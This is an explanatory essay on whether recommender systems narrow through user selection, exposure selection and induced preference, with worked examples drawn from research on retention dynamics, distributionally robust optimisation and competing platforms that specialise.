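# Echo chambers and audience specialisation: whether learning from the users who choose a system narrows it

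## What does it mean for a recommender to narrow?

A recommender picks items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders fill social media feeds, queue up the next video, suggest songs and arrange the front pages of online shops. Companies train most of them on records of what their users click, watch and skip. People tend to stay with services that suit them and gradually leave those that don't. Critics have worried since the early 2000s that personalised media narrow something, and the usual names for the result are "echo chamber" and "filter bubble". Writers often use these names to mean different things. They could mean that a platform serves a narrower audience, that it holds a narrower range of data, or that the people who use it become narrower themselves.

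### How a recommender works

A good deal about how these systems work is public, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out, although public debate often treats them as black boxes. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, last updated in June 2026, describes four steps. The system gathers a pool of public posts, looks up signals such as how the user has engaged with similar posts, predicts how the user would react to each candidate, and sorts the candidates by those predictions. The predicted reactions include how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it or take a screenshot of it. For posts from friends and followed pages, Meta runs more than 100 prediction models and combines their outputs into one "relevance score" per post.

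X has published code for its "For You" feed, and the notes to the May 2026 version describe how the system scores posts. A model estimates the probability of each of 15 reactions, such as likes, replies, blocks and reports. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 5 and a block −20. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.1% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. A more provocative post, with chances of 6%, 6% and 1%, scores 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.16, so it ranks below the first.

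The system then records what the user did and retrains. *TAGR* (2026) describes this process in live-stream advertising at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, on a system that serves more than 400 million people a day. The model trains continually on small batches of logged reactions, and the platform periodically deploys the updated version. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that imitates this routine on a recommender built with TikTok data. The model trains on 47 consecutive slices of the log, and each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

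A log of this kind contains no reactions from people who don't use the platform and no reactions to items the system didn't show, and retraining on the log doesn't supply them. Companies do use rules to add some variety. Meta avoids showing several posts from the same page in a row, and X lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors. But ten different authors can all post about the same subject, so these rules guarantee little about the range of topics or opinions in a feed.

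### Loss, and whose loss it is

To tell whether a model has become narrow, we need a measure of how badly it serves people, called the *loss*. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of competing platforms, uses several measures, including squared error, which is the squared difference between a user's real response and the predicted one. In the paper, a *learner* is a platform's model, which keeps retraining on data from the people who use that platform.

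A learner's *observed loss* is its average loss over the people who choose the platform. Its *full-population loss* is the average over everyone, including people who never open the app.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose that 20 of 100 people love opera and would rate a three-hour opera broadcast 9 out of 10, while the other 80 would give it a 3. Only the opera lovers use the platform, so its learner has only received 9s and predicts a 9 for anyone. The table compares that learner with two alternatives.

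| Model | Average loss, 20 opera lovers (observed loss) | Average loss, 80 others | Full-population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 9 for everyone | 0 | 36 | 28.8 |
| Predicts 4.2 for everyone | 23.04 | 1.44 | 5.76 |
| Predicts 9 for opera lovers, 3 for others | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that predicts 9 for everyone and the model that predicts correctly for all 100 people both have an observed loss of zero, so an operator who looks only at the platform's logs cannot tell them apart.

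The model that predicts 4.2 is too crude to distinguish the two groups. Its prediction, the average of all 100 ratings, is the best single guess, but switching to it would ruin the service for existing users. A model that can tell the groups apart could serve the other 80 without serving the opera lovers any worse, if the platform had some ratings from that group to train on.

*Specialisation* means that a learner's loss falls for some groups and rises for others because of whose data it receives. *Overspecialisation* is specialisation that leaves the learner with a low observed loss but a high full-population loss. Narang and colleagues prove that this can happen in their setting even when a good general model exists.

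A narrow model isn't necessarily a bad one. An opera service, for example, may not need to predict what people outside its audience think of opera. Narang and colleagues assume that the goal for every learner is low loss over the full population, whereas the earlier work they build on evaluated each learner on its own users. Someone who rejects their assumption could interpret the same numbers as those of a healthy niche business. The assumption is easier to accept for a service that aims to reach everyone.

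### Three processes that share a name

*User selection* is the process by which people join, leave or switch platforms. It determines whose data each learner receives, so it narrows the learner's audience. People choose platforms partly for their quality, but habit, familiarity and the presence of friends also keep them on a platform. Formal papers call this attachment "inherent preference"; a plainer name is *platform loyalty*. In the model that Narang and colleagues use, each user goes to the platform they are loyal to with probability τ (tau), and otherwise goes to whichever platform has the lowest loss for them. Model quality therefore has no effect on users' choices at τ = 1 and fully determines them at τ = 0.

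*Exposure selection* happens within a platform. The recommender determines which items appear, and therefore which reactions it can record. This narrows the data. If the system stops offering someone rock songs, it can no longer record whether that person would have played them, and the next round of training has less information about that user.

An *induced preference* is a taste or opinion that exists because of what the recommender showed, unlike a *prior taste*, which is what a person would like or choose before the recommender has influenced them. With induced preferences, any narrowing takes place in the person.

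Three different changes can produce the same shift in what people play. Suppose a music service has 50 jazz listeners and 50 rock listeners who all play the same number of songs, so jazz makes up half of all plays. A year later it makes up 71%. Thirty of the rock listeners may have cancelled, leaving 50 jazz listeners out of 70. Or all 100 may have stayed, but the recommender now fills most slots with jazz and people play what it recommends. Or some of the rock listeners may have come to love jazz and would now choose it without a recommender. The share of jazz alone cannot distinguish these explanations, though the total number of plays would help a little, since it falls when people leave.

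Other evidence can distinguish user selection, exposure selection and induced preference. Cancellation records provide evidence about user selection. To study exposure selection, the service can randomly vary what it offers and observe how people respond. Induced preference is the hardest to identify because someone has to measure people's tastes away from the recommender, preferably both before and after they start using it.

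The remedies differ too. *Exploration*, which means showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn, can fill gaps in the data about people who still use a recommender, but once its rock listeners have left, it can't learn about them this way. *Probing*, which means querying a rival's model and training on its answers, is one proposed way to learn about people a platform doesn't serve.

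The processes also feed one another. A rock listener whose recommendations have filled up with jazz has one more reason to cancel.

### Where the words came from

The worry about narrowing is older than recommenders. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) trace it to the 1950s and to figures such as the novelist Philip K. Dick, who imagined a "homeostatic newspaper". They credit the legal scholar Cass Sunstein with popularising the term "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001.

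In *Democracy and the Internet*, Sunstein (2001) feared that people would narrow what they saw mostly through their own choices. New technology let consumers filter their news, and the extreme case was the "Daily Me", a news package that each reader designs in full. A city newspaper shows readers stories they would never have picked and gives them stories in common with their neighbours, which the Daily Me does not. Sunstein connected this to group polarisation, an older finding in psychology that like-minded people tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view after talking among themselves. This happens because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and want the group to think well of them.

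The essay mentions software that learns a user's tastes only briefly, when it describes the television recorder TiVo. Sunstein could point to studies of group polarisation from more than a dozen countries, but his prediction that the web as a whole would work like the discussion groups in those studies was conjecture.

Ten years later, the writer Eli Pariser focused on the software. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from Pariser's 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, describes websites as "prediction engines" that guess what each person wants from their past behaviour and that of similar people. Pariser thought three things about this were new. Each person is alone in their bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because sites don't show users the assumptions made about them. And people don't choose to enter it, as they choose to turn on Fox News. Pariser,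 who also argued from examples, was describing exposure selection and suggesting that it changes how people think.

Later writers use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" in different ways. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "echo chamber" for both ideas, partly because Sunstein's later work included algorithms. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a filter bubble, which happens to an individual, from an echo chamber, which is an environment that reinforces opinions or choices within a group. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reserves "echo chamber" for groups that teach their members to distrust outsiders. Hartmann and colleagues cite him, but few of the studies they review test this definition. Narang and colleagues use the term for platforms whose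 models fit their existing audience and cannot serve anyone else, which can happen without anyone's opinions changing.

### Why the studies disagree

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 quantitative studies of echo chambers on social media and counted 76 that support the idea, 27 with mixed results and 26 that find little or no support. The results differ largely by method. Researchers who look for clusters of like-minded users, usually by mapping who interacts with whom on one platform, tend to find echo chambers, while those who measure what people come across in all their media, often through surveys, tend not to.

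Network maps and surveys can both be right about the same person. Someone may repost only political allies on Twitter and still watch the evening news, read a local paper and argue with a brother-in-law. The network map records the reposts, and the survey covers the rest. Results on political engagement also differ by method. In one survey in the review, political involvement was associated with a lower risk of being in an echo chamber, while in several studies of platform data, heavier engagement was associated with a higher risk.

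The tally of 76 against 26 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Hartmann and colleagues judged the designs too different to pool in a meta-analysis, and they warn that journals may favour positive findings. They still read the evidence as supporting the hypothesis on the whole. That is a fair summary for clusters of like-minded users, but finding such clusters doesn't show whether a recommender put people in them.

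Measures of the filter bubble vary just as much. In examples collected by Stray and colleagues, one team measured the share of news sites a person visited over four weeks whose politics opposed their own. Another measured the average political slant of the videos YouTube recommended. A third used a simulation to compute how far people's opinions differ from those of their network neighbours. These measure behaviour, a system's output and a hypothetical society, and a low value on one implies little about the others.

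In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), Albert, Leysen and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies by what the researchers in each had modelled, what they had varied and where they had looked for the bubble, stopping when further papers added nothing new. They identified three types, and some studies fall under more than one.

In an *algorithmic exposure bubble*, the system's recommendations narrow. Michiels and colleagues (2023), for example, measured the range of topics and political content in the recommendations of two news websites. In a *user-behaviour-narrowing bubble*, the range of what people click on and consume narrows. Anwar and colleagues (2024) simulated users with different habits and measured the variety of what they consumed. In a *preference-reinforcement bubble*, people's preferences narrow. Gausen and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of four algorithms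 on users' preferences.

The exposure type corresponds to exposure selection, and the preference type is close to induced preference, though a recommender can also entrench a taste the person already had. Narrowed behaviour is harder to classify. People may click on fewer kinds of thing because the system offers fewer or because they have come to want fewer, and we can't tell which from a count of clicks. A study that finds a narrow feed therefore doesn't contradict one that finds unchanged opinions, which matters when interpreting the experiments on political feeds.

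None of the three types covers user selection. Each places the narrowing in the recommendations, the behaviour or the preferences of people who are using the system. Stray and colleagues propose studying instead the loop between what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, but that loop also has no step at which a user leaves. People who quit are missing from a log of active users, so the average of those who remain can shift towards jazz, or towards one political party, without any change in anyone's feed or taste.

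## What happens to one platform when badly served users leave?

When a service works badly for some people and they quit, the next version of its learner trains on data from everyone else. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modelled this process mathematically in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their example is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. Discouraged speakers with those accents stop using it, so the company has fewer of their recordings to train on, and the recogniser may get even worse for those who remain. The model includes only one platform, so it does not cover users who switch to a rival.

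### The retention model

Users come from several groups, such as speakers with different accents, and the platform doesn't know who belongs to which. Every round has the same steps:

1. The platform trains its learner to have the lowest possible average loss over its current users.
2. Each user experiences some loss and then stays or leaves. A *retention function*, ν (nu), gives the fraction of a group that stays, which falls as the group's loss rises.
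3. A fixed number of new users, b, joins each group, and the platform retrains on everyone now present.

A group with N users and average loss R therefore has an expected size of N × ν(R) + b in the next round.

Training usually minimises a learner's average loss, which weights each group by its size. Suppose a service has 900 users with one accent and 100 with another. A change that lowers the loss by 1 for each of the 900 and raises it by 8 for each of the 100 reduces the average, so training will favour it. If the smaller group shrinks to 50, the same gain for the 900 will outweigh any rise below 18 for each of the 50.

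### How a small lead grows

The simplest example in the paper has two groups of users, one at position −1 and the other at +1, like people with opposite tastes. The learner makes one prediction for everyone, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that prediction and their position. Retention, the fraction of users who stay, is exp(−loss), so everyone stays if their loss is 0, and 37% stay if it is 1.

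When the groups are the same size, the best prediction is 0 and each group has a loss of 1. Suppose 632 people join each group every round. Both groups can then remain at 1,000 users, because 368 stay and 632 join.

Now suppose that by chance the +1 group has 1,010 users and the −1 group has 990, a lead of 20. The best prediction moves to 0.01, which lowers the loss of the +1 group to 0.980 and raises the loss of the −1 group to 1.020. Of the 1,010 users in the +1 group, 379 stay, compared with 357 of the 990 in the −1 group. Each group gains 632 newcomers, so the lead grows to 22.

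The same calculation works for any small lead d. If the groups have n + d/2 and n − d/2 users, the best prediction is d/(2n). The losses are then roughly 1 − d/n and 1 + d/n, and the fractions that stay are roughly (1 + d/n)/e and (1 − d/n)/e, where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. Ignoring terms in d², the numbers of users who stay are (n + 3d/2)/e and (n − 3d/2)/e. The newcomers cancel out, so the new lead is (3/e) × d, or about 1.10 times the old one. If both groups stayed at the same rate of 1/e, the lead would be only d/e. The learner's shift towards the larger group adds the other 2d/e.

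At this rate a small lead doubles about every seven rounds. The approximation breaks down as the lead grows, but the gap between the groups keeps widening. The only other resting points are the extremes, where the learner predicts one group's position exactly. The table shows this progression, assuming the full population is split evenly between the two positions.

| Split of users | Prediction | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Larger group staying | Smaller group staying | Observed loss | Full-population loss |
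|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 1 | 1 |
| 75:25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 78% | 11% | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Close to 100:0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 2% | 0 | 2 |

This would look like success to the platform's operator, since observed loss falls to zero and the total number of users rises as members of the larger group stop leaving. The smaller group never quite disappears because 632 people still join it every round, but almost all of them leave after one round.

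### When the balance holds

A balance between groups isn't always this fragile. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of loss functions, a point where all groups have equal size and equal loss is unstable if

ρ > (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)/K)

Here K is the number of groups, and ν′(R) is the slope of the retention function, which is negative. ρ (rho) measures how strongly the groups pull the learner in different directions. It is the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ, where ∇L lists how each group's loss responds to a change in the learner's parameters, and H is the Hessian, or curvature, of the average loss. The balance fails when a small change in the mix of users shifts so much loss from one group to another that the resulting departures outweigh the tendency of new arrivals to even out the mix.

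In the example, the two slopes are 2 and −2 and the Hessian is 2, so ρ is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. (The paper prints the Hessian as 1/2, which is its inverse.) The balance is unstable because ρ exceeds the right-hand side, which is 2(e − 1), or about 3.44.

The result depends on how users react to poor service, and greater sensitivity doesn't always increase specialisation. If users were twice as sensitive, with retention of exp(−2 × loss), a small lead would shrink to about 68% of its size each round, because 86% of users would leave every round at the balanced point and evenly split newcomers would dilute the lead. In practice newcomers may not be evenly split, since people who have heard that a product can't understand their accent may never try it.

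The groups don't compete if the learner can tell them apart, as in the opera example. In that case ρ is zero and the balance is stable, so the result is less worrying for large, flexible learners than for simple ones. However, the stability analysis assumes unlimited data, and even a flexible learner can serve a group badly if it has few examples from that group.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups of users as two clusters of points, and trained a linear classifier to sort the points into two classes. A single boundary could work well for both clusters, but the best boundary for either cluster alone was no better than chance on the other. Each cluster gained 1,000 new users per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate. At first the classifier was about equally accurate on both clusters. Chance differences then gave one cluster slightly more users, and in most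 runs its accuracy on the other fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

A newer theory reaches similar conclusions without assuming a fixed flow of newcomers. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models people who visit more often after good recommendations and less often after bad ones. It proves that the majority and the niche group both stay if their data look different enough for the recommender to separate them. If the groups look alike, the system moves towards losing the niche group when the majority's share of the population is above a threshold. Because this threshold moves as people change their habits, early growth in both groups does not guarantee that both will stay. In one simulation with two groups of equal size, both visited more at first, but the threshold then fell from 0.53 to 0.49, and the niche group eventually stopped visiting.

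### Training for the worst plausible mix

If minimising average loss causes the problem, one remedy is to minimise loss on the worst plausible mix of current users instead. Hashimoto and colleagues propose doing this with *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). The operator chooses the size of the smallest group worth protecting, say 20% of users. DRO then minimises the learner's highest loss across all reweightings of the data within a certain distance of the real mix. That distance is large enough to include a population made up entirely of the protected group. In practice, this means setting a threshold, ignoring losses below it, and penalising the rest by the square of how far they exceed it.

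DRO doesn't require the platform to know who belongs to which group, which is useful because many services don't collect demographic data. In the two-group example, DRO would hold the prediction at 0 even after the +1 group gained its lead of 20. Both groups would keep 37% of their users, and the lead would shrink to about 7 in the next round.

This protection can make predictions much worse for other users. In the opera example, the single prediction with the lowest average loss was 4.2. DRO would give 6 instead, which lowers the opera lovers' loss from about 23 to 9 but raises everyone else's from 1.44 to 9, and the average from 5.76 to 9. Whether this is an improvement is as much a moral question as a technical one. The paper defends the approach by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and acknowledges that it inherits the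 standard objections to Rawls, such as extreme aversion to risk.

In a single round, the DRO loss is guaranteed to be an upper limit on each group's loss if every group makes up at least the chosen minimum share. Over many rounds, the guarantee holds only if losses stay low enough and each group makes up enough of the newcomers, which is hard to verify. In the two-cluster simulation, DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when one cluster made up only 1% of the data, accuracy on it was 75%.

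A more basic weakness of DRO is that it treats high loss as a sign of a neglected group, although noise and attackers can produce high loss too. DRO would give extra weight to someone who types random characters into an autocomplete system, or to a coordinated group that feeds it junk. Conventional robust statistics discards such outliers, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown minorities and resist bad data. They also consider DRO unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. And since DRO can only reweight data the platform has, it can do little for a group that has already left.

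### The autocomplete study

To test the idea with people, Hashimoto and colleagues built ten autocomplete systems from tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Five used ordinary training and five used DRO. The share of African-American English in the training tweets ranged from 10% to 90%. The systems were simple even for 2018 and predicted each word from the one before it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with a system's help, then answered a survey. The researchers planned to collect 1,000 responses, 50 for each combination of system and dialect.

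For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and "retention" from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

However, nobody in the study had a service to leave. "Retention" was the share of workers who said they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The researchers fitted curves to the survey answers and used the curves in their retention model to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink, so the long-run results are inferences from a one-off survey. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so a worker who typed tweets in African-American English didn't necessarily speak it. The satisfaction question covered the whole task, so the answers could also reflect how workers felt about the clumsy on-screen keyboard.

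Based on the workers' comments, the researchers think people may have valued help with slang more than help with common words, but the training loss did not distinguish between the two. If so, a learner with low loss could still disappoint its users, and a platform would need to know what its users care about to predict who would leave.

### Fairness rules that make departure worse

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, asked whether common fairness rules would stop groups from shrinking. In their model, a system scores people from two groups and gives a positive decision, such as a loan, to everyone above a threshold, which can differ between the groups. As in the earlier model, some users leave each round and a constant number of new ones arrive.

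They studied four rules. The first applies the same threshold to everyone. The second, "statistical parity", requires the same rate of positive decisions in both groups. The third, "equal opportunity", requires in their version the same rate of false positives, and the fourth, "equalised loss", requires the same average loss. They prove that under any of the first three, once a group's share of users starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking, provided that the distributions of scores are fixed and meet some technical conditions. This holds whether people leave because of errors or because the system does too little to favour qualified members of their group over unqualified ones.

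This happens because these rules tie the two thresholds together. With no fairness rule, the best threshold for each group depends only on that group's data, so it stays the same if the group shrinks. A rule that links the thresholds forces a compromise, which moves towards the larger group's best threshold.

In this model, small differences in retention can lead to large differences in group size. If both groups gain the same number of newcomers, but one retains 95% of its users each round and the other 90%, the first group ends up twice as large. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that a group with more newcomers could still become a small minority. They also ran the model on real income data, but they simulated the departures because the data didn't record people leaving a service.

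Equalised loss preserves the balance when errors drive people away, because groups with equal losses then leave at equal rates. But a platform can equalise losses by making its service worse for the better-served group, and the rule may fail if people leave for another reason, such as a rejected loan application. Later theory treats retention as one case of "performative prediction", in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) classifies earlier work on long-term fairness this way. All of these theories take the retention function as given, so how well they describe real platforms depends on whether bad service actually drives people away.

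### Do badly served users leave?

Shashidhar and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon Music, made the most direct comparison between groups, using logs of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They counted listeners as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of those who mostly played niche music left, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Listeners who left also tended to click on items further down their recommendation lists, which suggests that the recommender had ranked what they wanted too low.

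The theory predicts this pattern, but the data are observational. Niche listeners may have listened less often to begin with, or left because the catalogue lacked the music they wanted. When the researchers fitted their model to the logs, it predicted that niche users would leave, but this was another simulation, and what happened on the service itself may have been different.

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of bad service from differences between users, but few have tried to. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) studied a job-matching site where recruiters send messages to candidates. In the site's logs, users with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave. They therefore ranked candidates higher if they had received fewer than three messages, and compared the results with the normal rankings over four weeks, with about 20,000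 users exposed to each version. The odds of leaving were about 4% lower with the boost, but a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.128). Many users also appeared in both versions, which would have made any real effect harder to detect. The experiment does not show whether few matches cause people to leave or whether people who were going to leave anyway attract fewer matches.

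Four weeks may also be too short. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Participants said that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. Most short experiments correctly show whether the long-term effect is positive or negative, but changes to content quality are a known exception. Facebook once removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

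Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows mathematically that a short test can mislead even if users respond at once. In one simulation, a change raises recommendation quality by 75% for the worse-served users and lowers it by about 6% for the better-served ones. The number of users rises at first and stays above its old level until the seventh period, but eventually settles about 3.5% below it. This happens because the small harm affects a larger group and takes longer to build up. Methods like DRO could likewise shrink the total audience even when they help the worst-served users.

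Badly served users may also stay and adapt. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep diaries for two weeks, and 28 said they had changed the way they spoke to be understood. The study recruited only people who used voice technology at least a few times a month and had experienced errors, so it excluded anyone who had given up and can't show how common quitting is. But it does point to a gap in the retention model. If people switch to a standard accent when they talk to a device, the company loses recordings of their normal speech even though it keeps them as customers.

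A much larger experiment found something similar in web search. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) report a 2011 experiment with 2.2 million users of Microsoft's Bing, which gave a random group worse search results for 47 days. That group was active on about 0.3% fewer days, and the researchers found no sign that more of them abandoned Bing. For the first three days, they started more search sessions than the control group.

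The effect was much stronger among people who had made searches with badly degraded results. At its peak, they had about 20% fewer sessions per day than comparable users in the control group. They also made more easy searches, such as typing "facebook" to reach Facebook, and fewer hard ones. Such an engine keeps most of its users but receives less data on the searches it handles badly. The researchers suggested that people might be taking their harder searches to another search engine, but a single engine's logs don't include searches made elsewhere.

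## When users choose between rival platforms, do the models divide the population?

Users who leave a platform may go to a rival, whose learner then receives their data. Everyone may still be using some platform, and what matters is how the users and their data are divided among the platforms.

### How winning users changes a learner

Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Competing AI*, simulated platforms that compete for users and train only on the users they win. The simulation works as follows:

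1. Each learner starts with a few examples drawn at random from the whole population.
2. A user arrives, and every learner makes a prediction about them.
3. The user picks one learner. A learner with a correct prediction is e^α times as likely to win as one with an incorrect prediction.
4. The winner receives the user's data, including the correct answer, and adds it to its training data. The others receive nothing.

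The information parameter, α (alpha), measures how well users can tell which learner suits them. Suppose only one of four learners is right about a user. The user picks it 25% of the time if α is 0, 71% if α is 2, and almost always if α is 8. Users don't need to know the right answer themselves, since past experience could guide them to a suitable platform.

The researchers used three standard datasets: Postures (recordings of five hand gestures), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and Adult Income (census records for predicting people's earnings). At α = 0, competing learners had similar accuracy on every category. As α rose, they specialised on all three datasets. When four small neural networks competed on Postures at a high α, three became good at one gesture each and the fourth at two, and each was poor at the others. Among eight networks competing on Adult Income, one came to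 do better on men and another on women.

All the learners in a simulation used the same algorithm and drew their first examples from the same population, so the differences between them began by chance. A learner that started with more examples of fists was better at recognising them, so it attracted more users making fists and improved further. In Stanford HAI's *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020), Ginart emphasised that businesses don't have to choose a niche for this to happen.

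To measure the loss of accuracy, Ginart and colleagues reran the competition but gave each winner the data of a random person instead of the user who had picked it. Learners trained on their own users' data were less accurate over the full population than those trained on random people's data, and the gap grew as α rose. The gap was widest with an intermediate number of learners. With very many learners, each won so few users that its data had little chance to become biased.

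A version with recommenders gave similar results. Over 200,000 rounds, 64 simulated users chose between recommenders that offered them 12 items. Each user usually returned to the recommender that had served them best, but sometimes tried another at random. Competition made the recommenders worse at serving a randomly chosen user. The researchers generated the users' tastes from random numbers, so the result shows that the mechanism can work for recommenders, but not how strong it is on a real service.

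Ginart and colleagues also proved that competing learners can remain less accurate than a single learner across the full population, however long the competition lasts. For linear regression with perfectly informed users, the average full-population error of k competing learners can be at least 2k/(k + 1) times that of a single learner, which is 1.33 times for two learners and 1.82 times for ten. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so the gap could be much smaller for a typical population.

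Another of their proofs relies on the starting data missing a type of user by chance. Suppose one person in ten is of a certain type, and a platform starts with data on ten random people. There is a 35% chance that the data includes nobody of that type, in which case the learner gets every such person wrong. If a rival gets them right and users are perfectly informed, none of them will ever pick the first platform, so its learner never receives examples of that type. With 100 people in the starting data, the chance of missing this type falls to less than 1 in 30,000, but the chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of the population is still 37%. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that the effects appear no matter how much data a company has. This is true in the sense that there can always be a rarer type, but missing a very rare type does little harm.

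### How many rivals are best for users?

A learner can get worse for the general population while users get better service, because users don't choose a platform at random. Ginart and colleagues therefore also measured the accuracy of the learners that users picked, and it was consistently higher when α was higher.

Adding rivals gave users more to choose from, but it left each learner with less data because the number of users was fixed. In one Postures simulation, accuracy for users was highest with 16 learners and lower with fewer or more. These learners used the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past example and gives the same answer.

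The best number of learners depended on α. When users chose almost at random, extra learners only split up the data, so a single learner was best. When users were very well informed, more learners always helped. Ginart and colleagues prove that for a range of α between these extremes, the best number is more than one but finite. Their proof assumes that the learners start out weak, that extra data bring diminishing returns, and that different learners' errors aren't too closely correlated.

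The figure of 16 is weak evidence for how many music services or search engines a country should have. The simulation had only 2,000 users, so 16 learners had about 125 each. Large commercial platforms have millions, and splitting their data might reduce their accuracy much less.

### Why each group ends up with one platform

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) developed a more general theory in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. The population consists of groups, which can be as broad as an age group or as narrow as one person. Each group divides its time between platforms and shifts it towards those whose models have a lower loss for that group. Each platform adjusts its model to lower the loss it observes. The theory doesn't require everyone to adjust at the same speed or by the same method.

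Its central quantity is the *total loss*, the average loss over everyone, counting for each person only the platforms they use. Full-population loss, by contrast, describes a single learner.

Dean and colleagues prove that total loss never rises, either when users move or when platforms retrain. We can add up the total by group or by platform. When users move, each group's average loss falls or stays the same, because the models haven't changed yet. When platforms retrain, each one's observed loss falls or stays the same, because the users haven't moved yet. But a single group's loss can rise, for example when its platform retrains to suit newcomers.

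The theory also predicts where this process will settle. An outcome is *stable* if a small disturbance, such as a few people switching platform, doesn't move the system far from it. Apart from some fragile ties, in every stable outcome all members of a group use the same platform.

To see why, suppose there are two equally large groups, at positions 0 and 1, and two platforms that each make one prediction for all their users. As before, the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the user's position. A fraction p of the group at 0 uses platform A and the rest use platform B, while the group at 1 does the reverse. Platform A's best prediction is then 1 − p, platform B's is p, and the total loss is p(1 − p).

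At p = 0.5, both platforms predict 0.5, and the total loss is 0.25. If p rises to 0.6, platform A predicts 0.4 and suits the group at 0 slightly better, so more of that group joins it. The total loss falls to 0.24, then to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 1, when each group has a platform to itself. The same happens in reverse if p starts just below 0.5. A graph of the total loss against p is a dome, lowest at p = 0 and p = 1.

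The general proof uses the same shape. For any fixed set of models, total loss is a linear function of how groups divide their time. If platforms always respond with their best models, total loss is the minimum of many such linear functions, so it is *concave*, or dome-shaped. A concave function reaches its lowest value at a corner of its region, and here each corner assigns each group entirely to one platform.

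The exception is a tie in which two platforms both serve a group as well as any model could. The group then has no reason to prefer either, so it may remain split between them. Dean and colleagues call these ties fragile because an arbitrarily small change in the loss functions can break them.

This process closely resembles *k-means clustering*, a standard method for sorting data points into k clusters. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. In Dean and colleagues' theory, user groups correspond to the points and the platforms' models to the centres. With losses like those in the example, users' positions limit which divisions can be stable. One platform can't keep the groups at 0 and 6 while a rival has only the group at 1, because at least one group would do better by switching.

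These results assume an idealised market in which platforms have unlimited data, each group's loss is a convex function of the model, and users eventually move entirely to whichever platform serves them best. The last assumption fails if, out of loyalty, 20% of a group always uses the same platform while the rest respond to quality. Total loss still never rises in that case, but the proof that each group ends up on one platform no longer applies.

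### A stable division can still be a poor one

K-means can stop at a clustering that is much worse than the best one, and competing platforms can get stuck in the same way. For example, groups at positions 0, 1 and 6 might make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population. The table compares a single platform with two ways a pair of platforms could divide these groups.

| Outcome | Predictions | Loss, group at 0 | Loss, group at 1 | Loss, group at 6 | Total loss |
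|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 24.50 | 2.95 |
| Division A: {0} and {1, 6} | 0 and 1.91 | 0 | 0.83 | 16.74 | 2.05 |
| Division B: {0, 1} and {6} | 0.5 and 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 |

Both divisions are stable, but total loss is about nine times as high in division A. If the group at 1 in division A moved to the platform that predicts 0, the other platform could serve the group at 6 alone. But the group at 1 stays because moving would raise its loss from 0.83 to 1. Neither platform can lower its observed loss, since each already makes the best prediction for its current users.

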